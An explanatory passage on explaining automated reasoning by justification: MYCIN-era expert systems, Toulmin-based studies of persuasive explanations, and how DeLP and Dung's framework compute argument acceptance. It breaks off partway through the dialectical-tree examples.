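# Explanation as justification: using argument graphs to show why an automated reasoning system accepted a conclusion

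## What does it mean to explain a conclusion by justifying it?

An automated reasoning system is a computer program that draws conclusions from stored information by applying explicit rules. When it reaches a conclusion, its user may want to know why. One way to explain the conclusion is to justify it, which means showing the reasons for accepting it, any reasons against it, and how the system handled those opposing reasons.

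The system stores its information in a knowledge base, which contains facts, such as "there are big waves at the beach today", and rules, which lead from some statements to others. A query is a statement that a user submits to the system, which answers whether the knowledge base supports it. Answering a query can be harder than looking something up because rules can conflict. In an example from *Defeasible logic programming* (García and Simari, 2014), one rule is that big waves normally make it a nice day for surfing, and another is that rain normally makes it a bad one. Both rules are defeasible, meaning that they normally hold but contrary reasons can override them. If the waves are big and it is raining, both rules apply and their conclusions contradict each other.

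García and Simari's system, Defeasible Logic Programming (DeLP), can give four answers to the query "it is a nice day for surfing." "Yes" means that a reason for the statement survives all objections, and "no" means that a reason for its opposite does. "Undecided" means that neither side wins, and "unknown" means that the statement uses terms missing from the knowledge base. If the rain rule ranks above the wave rule, the answer is "no." If neither rule ranks above the other, the answer is "undecided." But DeLP also answers "undecided" when the knowledge base holds no reasons on either side, so a user who sees only that word cannot tell whether there are no reasons or the opposing reasons are deadlocked.

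### Why displaying the rules was not enough

Researchers faced the problem of explaining such answers in the 1970s with expert systems, programs that applied rules gathered from human specialists. The best known is MYCIN, a Stanford program that diagnosed infections and recommended drugs. Its explanations started as a debugging aid. As its builders recount in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe added a command that printed, as LISP code, the rule being considered. The team realized that physicians could use the same information in English, so they wrote a translator. Randall Davis then expanded the command into two, WHY and HOW.

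*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine the category of the organism, and prints the rule it is trying to apply. It has already established three of the rule's conditions, which concern the organism's staining, shape and need for oxygen. If the patient caught the infection outside hospital, the rule gives strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty) for a particular family of bacteria. If the physician types WHY again, MYCIN moves up a level and explains that the category helps to identify the organism. The HOW command moves down a level, to how MYCIN established a condition. For the organism's need for oxygen, MYCIN cites another rule, but for the staining result it prints "You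 said so" because the physician entered that result.

Both commands read from a record that the builders called the history tree; WHY moved up the tree and HOW moved down. Each node stood for a goal and listed the rules the program had tried for it and whether each had succeeded. When a rule needed more information, it created a new goal beneath the current one.

The weakness of the method became clear when William Clancey tried to teach medical students from the same rules, using a tutoring program called GUIDON. One rule was not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to patients under eight. MYCIN could print that rule, but its knowledge base did not include the reason for it. Clancey (1983) explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth.

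MYCIN could not explain the order of its questions either. It tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was just the order in which people had entered them. Within a rule, the order of the conditions often made medical sense, but the rule did not record why. For example, the program would establish that the patient had meningitis before it considered whether the meningitis was bacterial. Other conditions mainly controlled whether the program went on to check later ones. One rule checked that the patient was over 17 before it checked for alcoholism, on the assumption that children are not alcoholics, but in a printout the age check looks like another piece of medical evidence.

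### Trace, justification and strategy

Out of this experience came a division of explanations into three kinds. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, illustrates them with an imaginary car-repair program that has concluded that a clogged fuel filter made an engine die:

- A **trace** explanation gives the steps that the system took. The user reported a spluttering engine, and a rule links spluttering to the filter.
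- A **justification** gives the reason behind a step. A clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor.
- A **strategic** explanation gives the plan that the system was following. There were three engine subsystems to check, and the symptoms pointed to the fuel system, so the program started there.

MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands produced traces. Clancey's later program NEOMYCIN stored its plan explicitly, so it could also explain its strategy. If a user asked why it mattered whether a patient had recently been in hospital, NEOMYCIN could answer that it was filling out the diagnosis by looking into the patient's medical history. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) tested all three kinds of explanation on practising auditors.

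The word "justification" has a narrower meaning in this scheme than in ordinary use. Ordinarily it covers any reasons offered to show why someone should accept a conclusion. Here it means the support for a single rule, and "rule justification" is a safer name for it. *Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement* (1985) draws the line in the same place: a trace supports a conclusion with the chain of rules that led to it, while a justification records the deeper knowledge behind one of those rules. (Southwick calls this a "deep" explanation, a term that other writers use for explanations fitted to what the user already knows.)

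Justifications for rules have no natural stopping point. Clancey observes that justifying the tetracycline rule soon leads to the theory of chemical bonding, and that people stop asking once the explanation reaches something familiar, such as not wanting black teeth. But a familiar explanation can be false. For a long time, medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis because bacteria "eat" glucose. Biologists have discredited that explanation, but it still helps students remember a useful rule.

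When Clancey and colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively. So a reason can support a rule without playing any part in the reasoning of the people who use it. The team had once thought of rule explanations as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) instead called them after-the-fact design rationales, which help later readers see why someone wrote the rule but do not prove it correct.

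### Arguing for a conclusion and explaining it

Clancey used "explain" and "justify" as synonyms, but the philosopher Douglas Walton thought it was a mistake to conflate them. According to *A new dialectical theory of explanation* (Walton, 2004), the purpose of an argument is to get the hearer to accept something in doubt, while the purpose of an explanation is to help them understand something they already accept. "Cows can digest grass because they have a long digestive system with the right enzymes" is an explanation, since nobody doubts that cows digest grass. The test is whether the hearer accepts or doubts the statement at issue. Wording is a poor guide because "therefore" and "thus" appear in both.

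The same sentence can therefore be an argument or an explanation, depending on the purpose of the conversation. In an example from *Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue* (Bex and Walton, 2011), Allen tells Beth that a city should preserve its old warehouses because they are architecturally valuable. Beth asks why they are so valuable, and Allen replies that older buildings give the town its character. His reply is an argument if Beth doubted that the warehouses were valuable, and an explanation if she accepted that they were and wanted to know what made them so.

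Whether we call something an argument or an explanation matters because the two have different standards. Suppose a bank customer names a friend as a credit reference and then vouches for the friend. As an argument that the customer is trustworthy, this is circular and proves nothing. An explanation, however, can be circular without being fallacious.

This is a problem for the idea of explaining an answer by justifying it. Someone who asks why the system answered "no" to the surfing query may well doubt that the day is bad for surfing. By Walton's test, reasons offered to remove that doubt are an argument, so a designer who calls them an explanation has mislabelled them. García, Chesñevar and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Formalizing dialectical explanation support for argument-based reasoning in knowledge-based systems* that no one had formally worked out how argument and explanation relate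 in systems that reason by argument.

García and Simari cite Walton's distinction and respond by specifying what their system explains. DeLP collects the rules that support a claim into an argument and works out which arguments conflict. An argument graph shows this kind of analysis, with arguments as nodes and attacks as arrows. The system uses the attacks and any preferences between arguments to calculate a status for each claim, such as accepted or rejected.

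García and Simari set out to explain how a claim got its status. The user may doubt that it is a bad day for surfing, but can hardly doubt that the system answered "no", because the answer is on the screen. An account of how the system arrived at "no" therefore passes Walton's test as an explanation, even though it consists of arguments.

This reply works, but it shows only that the system's verdict has been explained, and leaves open whether a user who understands the verdict ought to believe it. It also accepts Walton's test, which has critics. Gascón (2023) argues in *Tras la diferencia entre argumentación y explicación* that the standard criteria for separating arguments from explanations have several problems.

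García and Simari give weaker support for their claim that their explanations are understandable. They take their definition of explanation from Lacave and Diez's *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (2004), which requires an explanation to be understandable to its receiver and to meet the receiver's expectations. They argue that their explanations are understandable because they show every argument considered, with its status and its relations to the others, but this much detail can also overwhelm the reader. Lacave and Diez note that it was very difficult to get a coherent argument from MYCIN when the chain of rules was long.

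### Three questions in one "why?"

A user who asks "why?" about a conclusion may want to know why it is true, why anyone should accept it, or why the system produced it.

Another of Bex and Walton's examples shows that the reason a claim is true can differ from the reason people accept it. The Challenger spacecraft exploded after liftoff because an O-ring, a type of seal, failed in one of its booster rockets. People saw the explosion on television, and that is why they accept that it happened. The broadcast did not cause the explosion, and hardly anyone's belief in the explosion rests on facts about O-rings. *Argument and Explanation in Mathematics* reports the philosopher Carl Hempel's view that arguments and explanations both answer why-questions and differ only in whether the conclusion is in doubt. The Challenger case suggests that the answers can also differ in content.

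The reasons for accepting a conclusion can also differ from the reasons why a system produced it. Lacave and Diez describe REX, a prototype that Wick and Thompson built to explain the results of expert systems. REX used clues about a system's reasoning to construct a new account from a separate body of explanatory knowledge. Wick and Thompson pointed out that people explain their own problem solving in much the same way, leaving out steps and sometimes adding arguments that played no part in the solution. Such an account may give excellent reasons to accept a conclusion but misdescribe how the system reached it. Conversely, the numbering of MYCIN's rules partly explains why it asked one question before another, but gives no reason to believe a diagnosis.

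The three questions have different answers in the case of the tetracycline rule. If the patient is six, MYCIN rules out the drug because the recorded age is below eight and a rule excludes such patients. The advice is correct because the drug can damage a young child's teeth. A doctor who doesn't know about the damage might still accept the advice because specialists in infectious disease supplied the rule.

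One explanation can answer both "why did the system produce this conclusion?" and "why should I accept it?" when it gives the reasons from which the system computed the conclusion and the user accepts them as good reasons. DeLP meets the first condition by design, because its explanation consists of the same structures that it generated to decide the query. If the rain rule outranks the wave rule, for example, then "it is raining, rain normally spoils surfing, and that rule outranks the one about waves" explains why DeLP answered "no" and gives the user a reason to agree.

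Whether the second condition holds depends on the user. A surfer who thinks the ranking is backwards learns from the same display how the system arrived at "no", but gets no reason to believe it. Such an explanation can still be useful, and García and Simari recommend theirs to programmers for finding errors in a knowledge base. For a learned model such as a neural network, even the first condition needs separate evidence, because the displayed reasons may not be what produced the output.

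An argument graph shows why the system accepted a conclusion, but not necessarily why the conclusion is true. Clancey found the same gap in MYCIN. The beach knowledge base, for example, has a rule that rain spoils surfing but doesn't include the reason. The graph can show the cause behind a rule only if whoever wrote the knowledge base encoded it as further facts and rules. Even without that cause, the graph improves on a trace of only the winning steps because it also shows the opposing argument and how it was defeated.

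## Why is justification held to be an effective explanation?

Researchers who defend justification as a form of explanation cite a 1995 experiment on twenty practising auditors. *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* reports the experiment and concludes that explanations can make an expert system's advice more acceptable, and that justification does the most to change users' attitudes towards the system.

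*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure. The auditors, all with more than six years of experience, read six conclusions about a fictional medical products company. The expert system was simulated, and the experimenters wrote its output. After a practice case that included all three types of explanation, each auditor rated how strongly they believed a conclusion, chose to see a trace, a justification or a strategic explanation, and then rated their belief again. The experimenters were interested in the change between the two ratings.

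The auditors preferred traces and justifications to strategic explanations, and spent longer reading them. The change in the auditors' beliefs, rather than their preferences or reading time, separates justification from trace.

Twenty people is a small sample, although comparing each auditor's second rating with their first removes some of the noise. A bigger worry is that the auditors chose which explanation to open. An auditor who opens a justification because a conclusion looks doubtful has more room to change their mind than one who opens a trace out of curiosity. People also wrote the explanations, so the experiment shows the effect of a competently written justification, which a program in 1995 may not have been able to produce.

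Ye published a second experiment on explanations for auditors in the same year. Nunes and Jannach (2020) review 217 papers on systems that give advice in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations*. They list Ye's result, that justification persuaded users better than trace or strategy did, under persuasiveness, which they define as convincing users that a suggestion is appropriate. They define effectiveness separately, as helping users assess whether the suggestion is appropriate.

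### What the auditors read

The three types of explanation came from earlier research on expert systems, including Clancey's. Ye and Johnson gave them a theoretical basis in a model of argument that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin published in 1958. Toulmin's standard example is a lawyer who argues that a client is a British citizen because the client was born in Bermuda. British citizenship is the claim, and the birthplace is the data. The warrant connecting them is that people born in Bermuda are normally British citizens. If someone challenges the warrant, the lawyer can cite the nationality laws, which are its backing. Toulmin's full model also includes rebuttals, which are circumstances in which the warrant doesn't apply, such as both parents being foreigners.

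The model fits the examples of the tetracycline rule and the surfing query:

| Part | Tetracycline | Surfing |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Do not prescribe tetracycline | It is a bad day for surfing |
| Data | The patient is six | It is raining |
| Warrant | Patients under eight should not have it | Rain normally spoils surfing |
| Backing | It permanently blackens growing teeth | None in the knowledge base |

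A trace gives the data, the claim and the warrants, which are the rules that connect the two. A rule justification gives the backing. A strategic explanation does not fit naturally into the table because it concerns the order in which the system worked.

According to Mueller and colleagues, "justification" in the experiment had its narrow sense, the rationale for each inferential step. Gönül, Önkal and Lawrence (2006) read the term the same way in *The effects of structural characteristics of explanations on use of a DSS* (decision support system). So the auditors changed their minds most when they read why the rules were reasonable. The experiment did not test justification in the broad sense of reasons for accepting a conclusion, because a trace also gives such reasons.

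### Does the result carry over to argument graphs?

Liao and van der Torre (2020), in *Explanation Semantics for Abstract Argumentation*, cite Ye and Johnson's finding in their opening paragraph and then observe that formal argumentation offers various ways to explain a decision in terms of justification. They propose explaining an argument's acceptance by naming other accepted arguments that defend it by attacking its attackers.

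In one example, a diner chooses between meat and fish, and between driving and taking a taxi. The diner would like red wine, but not with fish or when driving. If the diner chooses meat and a taxi, red wine becomes acceptable. The theory explains this either by the choice of meat, which removes the first objection to the wine, or by the choice of a taxi, which removes the second.

That is a reasonable account of how the wine came to be acceptable, but it leaves out why red wine conflicts with fish or why a driver should avoid it. Those reasons are backing, which distinguished a justification from a trace in the auditing experiment. In Ye and Johnson's terms, a graph that shows only rules and conflicts is closer to a trace with the objections added. Their result does not directly support such a graph, and if anything it suggests that the graph lacks the most persuasive part of an explanation.

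The first of two replies to this is that a graph can include backing. *Justifying reasons* gives three conditions for a reason to justify a conclusion: the reason is itself justified, no exception undercuts the step, and the statement of the step's warrant is justified. A system that applied the third condition everywhere would need an argument for each of its rules. However, the condition exempts warrants that nobody has made explicit, so a rule can still support conclusions without any argument in its favour, as the rain rule does in the beach example.

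The communication scholar Goodnight distinguishes warrant-using arguments, which take their rule for granted, from warrant-establishing arguments, which defend the rule by giving valid reasons for the choice of backing. Most of what a rule-based system generates in answer to a query is warrant-using. It can give warrant-establishing arguments only if somebody has written down why each rule holds, and Clancey found that physicians often could not do this for rules they followed every day.

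*TRACE* (2026), a scheme for auditing the reasoning of AI agents, treats the backing for a warrant as a separate argument. The auditor asks what supports each warrant, and then asks the same about that support. If a step has no stated warrant, the auditor works out the smallest assumption that would connect its premise to its conclusion and asks whether the arguer makes that assumption. A step with no plausible warrant fails outright. An argument graph could record these findings as further nodes, and an explanation drawn from it would then be much closer to what the auditors read.

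The second reply is that graphs include what Toulmin calls rebuttals, which Ye and Johnson did not test. A graph shows the case against the conclusion and how that case failed, which could help users for reasons unrelated to backing. The nearest evidence in Nunes and Jannach is an experiment in which showing users the pros and cons of a suggestion increased trust and satisfaction, compared with no explanation, but made decisions less efficient. This is weak evidence for graphs, because a list of pros and cons doesn't show which reasons defeat which.

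*Improving the explanatory power of knowledge-based systems* (Nakatsu and Benbasat, 2003) did test rationale and structure separately. Its two-by-two experiment examined "deep" explanations, which are texts about the principles behind a recommendation, and diagrams of how the system's rules fit together, each with and without the other. Nunes and Jannach classify the combination as neutral for effectiveness. The diagrams showed a hierarchy of rules, with no attacks between arguments, but the result is a reason not to assume that structure plus rationale must lead to better decisions.

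### Other experiments on justification

A larger experiment supports the claim that users like justifications. In *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, Everett (1994) gave 260 students a simulated expert system that matched products to manufacturing processes, and varied the content of its explanations. Facts helped students clarify the advice, traces helped them duplicate the reasoning, and justifications led them to ratify it. Most of the students' opinions of the system depended strongly on whether it offered justifications.

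Everett takes this to mean that acceptance of an expert system may depend on justification. But justifications also improved the students' ratings of features that the justifications did not affect, such as the system's ease of use. This looks like a halo effect, in which a good impression of one feature improves impressions of the others. If a justification can make an unchanged interface seem easier to use, a user's increased confidence after reading one is poor evidence that the user has assessed the reasons in it.

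In other comparisons, justification was not the most effective type of explanation. Gönül and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lawrence and others on forecasting software. One type of explanation described the forecasting technique, which makes it a kind of trace. Another described what the forecast meant for the data at hand, which is closer to a justification. Both types increased acceptance of the forecasts.

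Tan, Tan and Teo (2012) studied a tool that advises shoppers on which product to buy, and their results went further against justification. Nunes and Jannach report that trace explanations did better than justification and strategy explanations on both effectiveness and usefulness, with no difference in satisfaction. This result and the auditing result can both be right, because the tasks are different. Still, it is striking that justification did best on persuasion, while trace did best on whether people could judge the advice.

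Justification may be held to be an effective explanation because its purpose is to persuade. Kasachkoff discusses this view, which matches Walton's account of arguments. An experiment that scores explanations by how much they change people's beliefs therefore tests how well they serve the purpose of a justification.

Experience also changes how people use explanations. In an experiment published in 2006, 64 insolvency professionals at partner or manager level and 82 at senior or staff level worked through a complex case with a fully functioning system rather than a simulation. The system offered general explanations while users were entering information (feedforward) and explained its recommendation afterwards (feedback). The less experienced group used more feedforward explanations and looked up more definitions and facts. The experts used more feedback explanations and more explanations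 of procedure.

Users in that experiment were more likely to follow the recommendation when the system could explain it. Among the experts, using more feedback explanations led to closer agreement with the system. Experience changed when people consulted explanations, but explanations still influenced the experts.

The case for basing explanations on Toulmin's model is partly theoretical. In *Explanations from intelligent systems*, Gregor and Benbasat reviewed the experimental work and argued that explanations with adequate justification should be more persuasive and lead to greater trust, agreement and satisfaction. They claimed only that users might accept the explanation, and possibly the system as a whole. They also found that people ignore explanations that take too much effort to reach. Everett similarly found that having to press even a single key could affect whether a student looked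 at an explanation.

Kim and Benbasat used the model to write reassurances for an online shop. The claim was that paying by credit card was safe, and the data were that customers generally pay nothing when someone misuses their card. The backing was that most card providers cap the customer's liability at 50 Canadian dollars and cover the charges. This backing helps a doubtful customer because it supplies a fact that the customer can check with someone other than the shop. Backing for a rule in an expert system helps in the same way if it cites evidence from outside the system, but it helps much less if it only restates the rule at greater length.

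Designers can also have a system supply the parts of an argument on request. *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations* (2021) adapts Toulmin's model to a system that recommends products based on customer reviews. The system first gives an argument for its recommendation, and the user can ask for further supporting arguments. This suits backing, since only some users will doubt any particular rule.

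### The explanation effect

All of this treats agreement as a good outcome. The main objection is that thinking about an explanation for a claim can make people more likely to believe the claim, whether or not the explanation is sound. Psychologists call this the explanation effect. It is a hazard for auditors, whose job requires scepticism.

Swinney (1995) gave 41 professional auditors a task about how much money a bank should hold in reserve against bad loans, along with a printout of an expert system's conclusion and explanation. Swinney compared the influence of the system's explanations with that of explanations the auditors wrote themselves, some favourable to the size of the reserve and some unfavourable. The concern was that a favourable explanation would make the auditor less cautious.

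Unfavourable explanations from the system influenced the auditors more than favourable ones did, so the auditors were evidently still more alert to reasons for concern than to reasons for comfort. This is encouraging for argument graphs, which can display reasons against a conclusion as well as for it, but the result comes from people trained to look for trouble.

Gönül and colleagues offer stronger evidence that explanations can raise agreement without improving judgement. They gave 116 business students thirty graphs of past data, each with a forecast and an explanation, and asked for their final forecasts. They measured acceptance by how little students adjusted the forecasts they were given. Every student saw the same data and forecasts, and only the length of the explanations and how confident they sounded varied. Long, confident explanations led students to accept more of the system's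 interval forecasts, which give a range within which the next value should fall.

The forecasts were equally good in every condition, so better advice cannot explain the extra acceptance. Longer explanations might have increased acceptance because they can contain more information about the forecasts, and Gönül and colleagues did find that explanations with higher information value were more effective. But a confident tone also increased acceptance, even though it adds no evidence about the data.

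A more charitable reading is that people often trust good advice too little. The same paper cites experiments in which students ignored a decision tool that was visibly outperforming them, even with real money at stake. An explanation that overcomes reluctance is useful in such cases. *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) found that vague explanations limited how much auditors thought about the evidence and led to judgements that indicated algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a computer. Specific explanations gave the auditors more to think about. This suggests that an argument is worth showing because users can examine its content, which is a better reason than its power to persuade.

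The important question is how explanations affect decisions when the advice is wrong, and Nunes and Jannach describe two relevant experiments. Ehrlich and colleagues found no overall effect of explanations on users' decisions, but on closer analysis they found that explanations helped only when the correct recommendation was among those offered. Wang, Pynadath and Hill had people work with a robot that explained its confidence and its sensor readings. The explanations improved decisions only when the robot's ability was low.

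These results conflict, and a likely cause is that the explanations differed in content. An explanation that argues for a recommendation is useful if the recommendation is right. A robot's report on its own sensors and confidence also gives its partner grounds for overruling it. An argument graph that shows only the arguments supporting the answer resembles the first kind of explanation. If the designer also includes a strong counterargument that was defeated only because of a debatable preference, the user can see where the answer might be wrong.

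### Acceptance, understanding and well-placed reliance

Acceptance means the user agrees with the system or follows its advice. Understanding means the user knows how the system reached its answer. Well-placed reliance means the user follows the advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Dhaliwal and Benbasat's framework for experiments, in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations* (1996), similarly separates effects on learning, perceptions and decision-making.

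An explanation can lead users to accept more answers without helping them judge which ones to rely on. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and users accept 70% of them without being able to tell right from wrong. They accept 56 right answers and reject 6 wrong ones, making 62 correct choices. Now suppose an explanation raises acceptance to 90% for right and wrong answers alike. Users then accept 72 right answers and reject only 2 wrong ones, making 74 correct choices.

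The explanation has improved users' overall accuracy, but they now catch two thirds fewer errors. More generally, if the system is right with probability *p* and users accept a share *a* of its answers regardless of whether they are right, users choose correctly with probability *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*). This rises with *a* whenever *p* is above one half. So when the system is usually right, a persuasive explanation can look successful even on a measure of accuracy without helping users identify which answers to doubt.

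If an explanation instead led users to accept 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, they would choose correctly 84 times, including 12 times when they caught an error. The gap between the two rates measures well-placed reliance. An experiment can detect this gap only if some of the advice is wrong and the experimenters know which. In auditing, where one missed error may be far worse than several needless checks, the gap matters more than the total number of correct choices.

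Ye and Johnson expected their findings to generalize to fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. Users in these fields most need help deciding whether to agree with a system's advice. Researchers will also find it hardest there to tell whether a user's change of mind was justified, because nobody can readily check the advice.

With an argument graph, experimenters can avoid this problem by building the knowledge base themselves. Mueller and colleagues recommend asking people to predict a system's output and to find its faults. For the surfing query, experimenters could test understanding by asking users what the system would answer if the rain stopped. They could test reliance by ranking the wrong rule highest in some versions of the knowledge base, showing users the resulting graph, and counting how many still accept the answer.

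## How does an argument graph decide whether a claim is accepted?

A system that reasons with arguments reaches an answer in four stages. It builds arguments from the facts and rules in its knowledge base, finds the attacks between them, uses preferences to decide which attacks count as defeats, and then calculates which arguments to accept.

The full version of DeLP's surfing example illustrates the first three stages. It is a cloudy Monday in the dry season, and the waves are big. The user is on holiday, the grass in the yard has grown, and a gardener is available for hire. Rain is no longer given as a fact, but clouds normally bring it. The query is whether to go surfing.

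### Building the arguments

DeLP has strict rules, which have no exceptions, as well as defeasible ones. The program builds an argument by chaining rules from the facts to the claim. In the surfing case, the user is on holiday, so by a strict rule the user is not working. People who are not working are normally not busy, and people who are not busy normally have spare time. Big waves normally make it a nice day. Spare time on a nice day is a reason to go surfing.

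Call the facts and strict rules Π and the defeasible rules Δ. An argument for a claim L is a set A of rules from Δ that meets three conditions:

1. Π and A together are enough to derive L.
2. Π and A together never yield both a statement and its negation.
3. No smaller part of A meets the first two conditions.

The argument for surfing is therefore a set of four defeasible rules. The facts and the strict rule help derive the claim, but they are not part of the argument because nothing in DeLP can challenge them.

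The second condition rules out some arguments before DeLP compares any. The knowledge base has a defeasible rule that people normally work on Mondays, and it is Monday. But the holiday rule is strict, so an argument that the user is working would contradict Π, and DeLP never builds it. For the same reason, a claim that follows from facts and strict rules alone can have no counterarguments.

### Finding the conflicts

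An argument attacks another when its claim conflicts with the other's claim or with any of the other's intermediate conclusions. The part of an argument that supports an intermediate conclusion is called a subargument. Clouds normally bring rain, and rain normally spoils surfing, so there is an argument that the day is not nice. This argument attacks the surfing argument at the step "it is a nice day". A second argument, that the long grass leads to yard work and yard work leads to being busy, attacks the surfing argument at the step "not busy".

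Other arguments attack both of these objections. It normally doesn't rain in the dry season, and someone who can hire a gardener normally has no yard work to do.

Two statements can conflict without one being the negation of the other. *A Comparative Study of Some Central Notions of ASPIC+ and DeLP* (García, Prakken and Simari, 2019) uses the example of John, who wears what looks like a wedding ring, which suggests that he is married, but often stays out late with his friends, which suggests that he is a bachelor. Strict rules state that a married man has a wife and a bachelor does not. DeLP treats "married" and "bachelor" as conflicting because adding both to Π produces a contradiction.

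### Turning attacks into defeats

The system compares an attacker only with the part of the argument it attacks, and the attack is a defeat unless the system prefers that part. When the dry-season argument attacks the claim that it will rain, DeLP compares that argument with the step from clouds to rain and ignores the rest of the objection that contains this step.

Designers can choose how DeLP compares arguments. In the examples in *Defeasible logic programming*, the designer ranks some defeasible rules above others. Argument A is then preferred to argument B if at least one rule in A outranks a rule in B and no rule in B outranks a rule in A. If each argument has a rule that outranks one in the other, neither is preferred.

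A defeater is **proper** if it is preferred to the part of the argument it attacks, and **blocking** if neither is preferred to the other. In the surfing example, the designer has not ranked the rule about waves against the rules about rain, so the rain argument is a blocking defeater of the surfing argument. The dry-season rule outranks the rule about clouds, so the dry-season argument is a proper defeater of the rain argument.

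Sometimes one argument can defeat another without the two being compared. A DeLP rule can depend on the absence of information, as in "if you cannot be sure that no train is coming, do not cross the tracks". Any argument that no train is coming defeats an argument that uses this rule, because it removes the assumption the rule depends on.

### Dung's framework

Once the system has determined which arguments defeat which, it can calculate their statuses regardless of what the arguments are about. Phan Minh Dung set out the standard theory of this calculation in 1995. An abstract argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a relation recording which arguments attack which. In a system with preferences, the calculation uses the defeats as this relation, which Dung calls "attack".

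The theory looks for sets of arguments that a reasonable person could accept together. It has two basic requirements:

- A set S is **conflict-free** if no argument in S attacks another argument in S or itself.
- S **defends** an argument A if, for every argument B that attacks A, some argument in S attacks B.

A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. An extension is a set that meets some further standard, and Dung's three best-known standards are these:

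- The **grounded** extension is the smallest set that contains exactly the arguments it defends.
- A **preferred** extension is an admissible set that cannot grow any larger and remain admissible.
- A **stable** extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

For a finite graph, a short procedure finds the grounded extension:

1. Accept every argument that has no attackers, or whose attackers have all been rejected.
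2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Repeat both steps until nothing changes.
4. Label the remaining arguments undecided.

In Dung's notation, F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. The procedure starts with the empty set, which defends only the arguments without attackers. It then applies F repeatedly until the set stops growing.

### Bob's evening

The procedure is easiest to follow on an example from *Defeasible logic programming*. Bob is an opera fan, and there is a show tonight. It is also Bob's birthday, when he usually gets together with friends, and one friend is bringing her baby. Should Bob go to the opera? The knowledge base supports four arguments:

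- **O1, for going:** there is a show tonight, and a show is a reason to go.
- **O2, against going:** it is Bob's birthday, so friends will come, and with friends coming he would probably stay at home.
- **O3, for going:** friends will come and there is a show, and having both is a reason to go.
- **O4, against going:** a friend is bringing a baby, which makes the opera a bad idea even with friends and a show.

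O1 and O2 are blocking defeaters of each other. The rankings make O3 a proper defeater of O2, and O4 a proper defeater of both O1 and O3.

O4 has no defeaters, so the procedure accepts it and rejects O1 and O3. Those were the only defeaters of O2, so the procedure accepts O2 on the second pass. Every argument is now either accepted or rejected, and Bob stays at home.

O3 defeats O2, but the procedure still accepts O2 because O4 defeats O3. This is called reinstatement. If the friend leaves the baby at home, O4 disappears and the other three arguments change status. The procedure then accepts O3, rejects O2 and accepts O1, so Bob goes to the opera.

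In the opera graph, the grounded extension is also the only preferred extension and the only stable one. The standards give different results when a conflict is unresolved. The surfing knowledge base has one such conflict, about how crowded the beach will be. Big waves normally bring many surfers (argument M), but on a Monday there are normally not many (argument N). The designer has not ranked the two rules, so M and N defeat each other.

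The grounded procedure leaves M and N undecided because each has a defeater that the procedure has not rejected. But each argument can defend itself by attacking the other, so {M} and {N} are both preferred extensions. M and N are each credulously accepted, meaning that each belongs to at least one preferred extension. Neither is sceptically accepted, which would require it to belong to all of them. Although both are credulously accepted, they cannot be accepted together because they attack each other.

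A ring of three arguments, in which A defeats B, B defeats C and C defeats A, is harder to resolve because no single argument defends itself and any two conflict.

| Graph | Grounded | Preferred | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's opera | {O2, O4} | {O2, O4} | {O2, O4} |
| Many surfers? | empty | {M} and {N} | {M} and {N} |
| Ring of three | empty | empty | none exists |

Every graph has exactly one grounded extension, which is convenient for a system that has to give one answer. However, the grounded extension is cautious, because it includes neither side of an unresolved conflict.

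### DeLP's dialectical trees

DeLP takes one argument for the query and builds a dialectical tree with that argument at the root, instead of labeling the whole graph. The children of each node are its defeaters, so the tree contains objections to the root, replies to those objections, and so on. Each path down from the root is an argumentation line. Counting the root as first, the odd-numbered arguments in a line support the root's claim and the even-numbered ones interfere with it.

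Without restrictions, a line could go on forever, with O1 and O2 defeating each other in turn. DeLP therefore requires every line to meet four conditions:

1. The line is finite.
2. The supporting arguments do not contradict one another when combined with Π, and neither do the interfering arguments. DeLP's term for this is "concordant".
3. No argument repeats a part of an earlier argument that has already come under attack.
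4. After a blocking defeater, only a proper defeater can follow.

Under the fourth condition, only a stronger argument can break a standoff. For the third condition, the 2004 definition of DeLP excluded every subargument of an earlier argument, while the 2014 version excludes only the part under attack.

Once the tree is complete, DeLP marks it from the bottom up. Every leaf is undefeated (U). A node higher up is undefeated if all its children are defeated (D), and defeated if at least one child is undefeated.

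The surfing argument has two children, the rain argument and the yard-work argument. The rain argument's only child is the dry-season argument, and the yard-work argument's only child is the gardener argument. These two replies are leaves, so they get a U. Both objections therefore get a D, the surfing argument gets a U, and the answer to "should I go surfing?" is "yes".

Bob's evening needs four trees. The tree for O1 is the deepest:

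- O1 (go): **D**
  - O2 (don't go): **U**
    - O3 (go): **D**
      - O4 (don't go): **U**
  - O4 (don't go): **U**

O1 has two defeaters, O2 and O4. O2 is a blocking defeater, so only a proper defeater can be used against it. O3 qualifies, but repeating O1 would break both the third and the fourth conditions. O4 then defeats O3 and has no defeaters itself. Marking from the bottom, O4 is undefeated, so O3 is defeated, O2 is undefeated, and O1 is defeated. O1 would be defeated even without the O2 branch, because O4 also defeats it directly.

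The second argument for going fares no better:

- O3 (go): **D**
  - O4 (don't go): **U**

O2 attacks O3 too, but O3 is preferred, so the attack is not a defeat and O2 does not appear in the tree.

The two arguments against going both survive:

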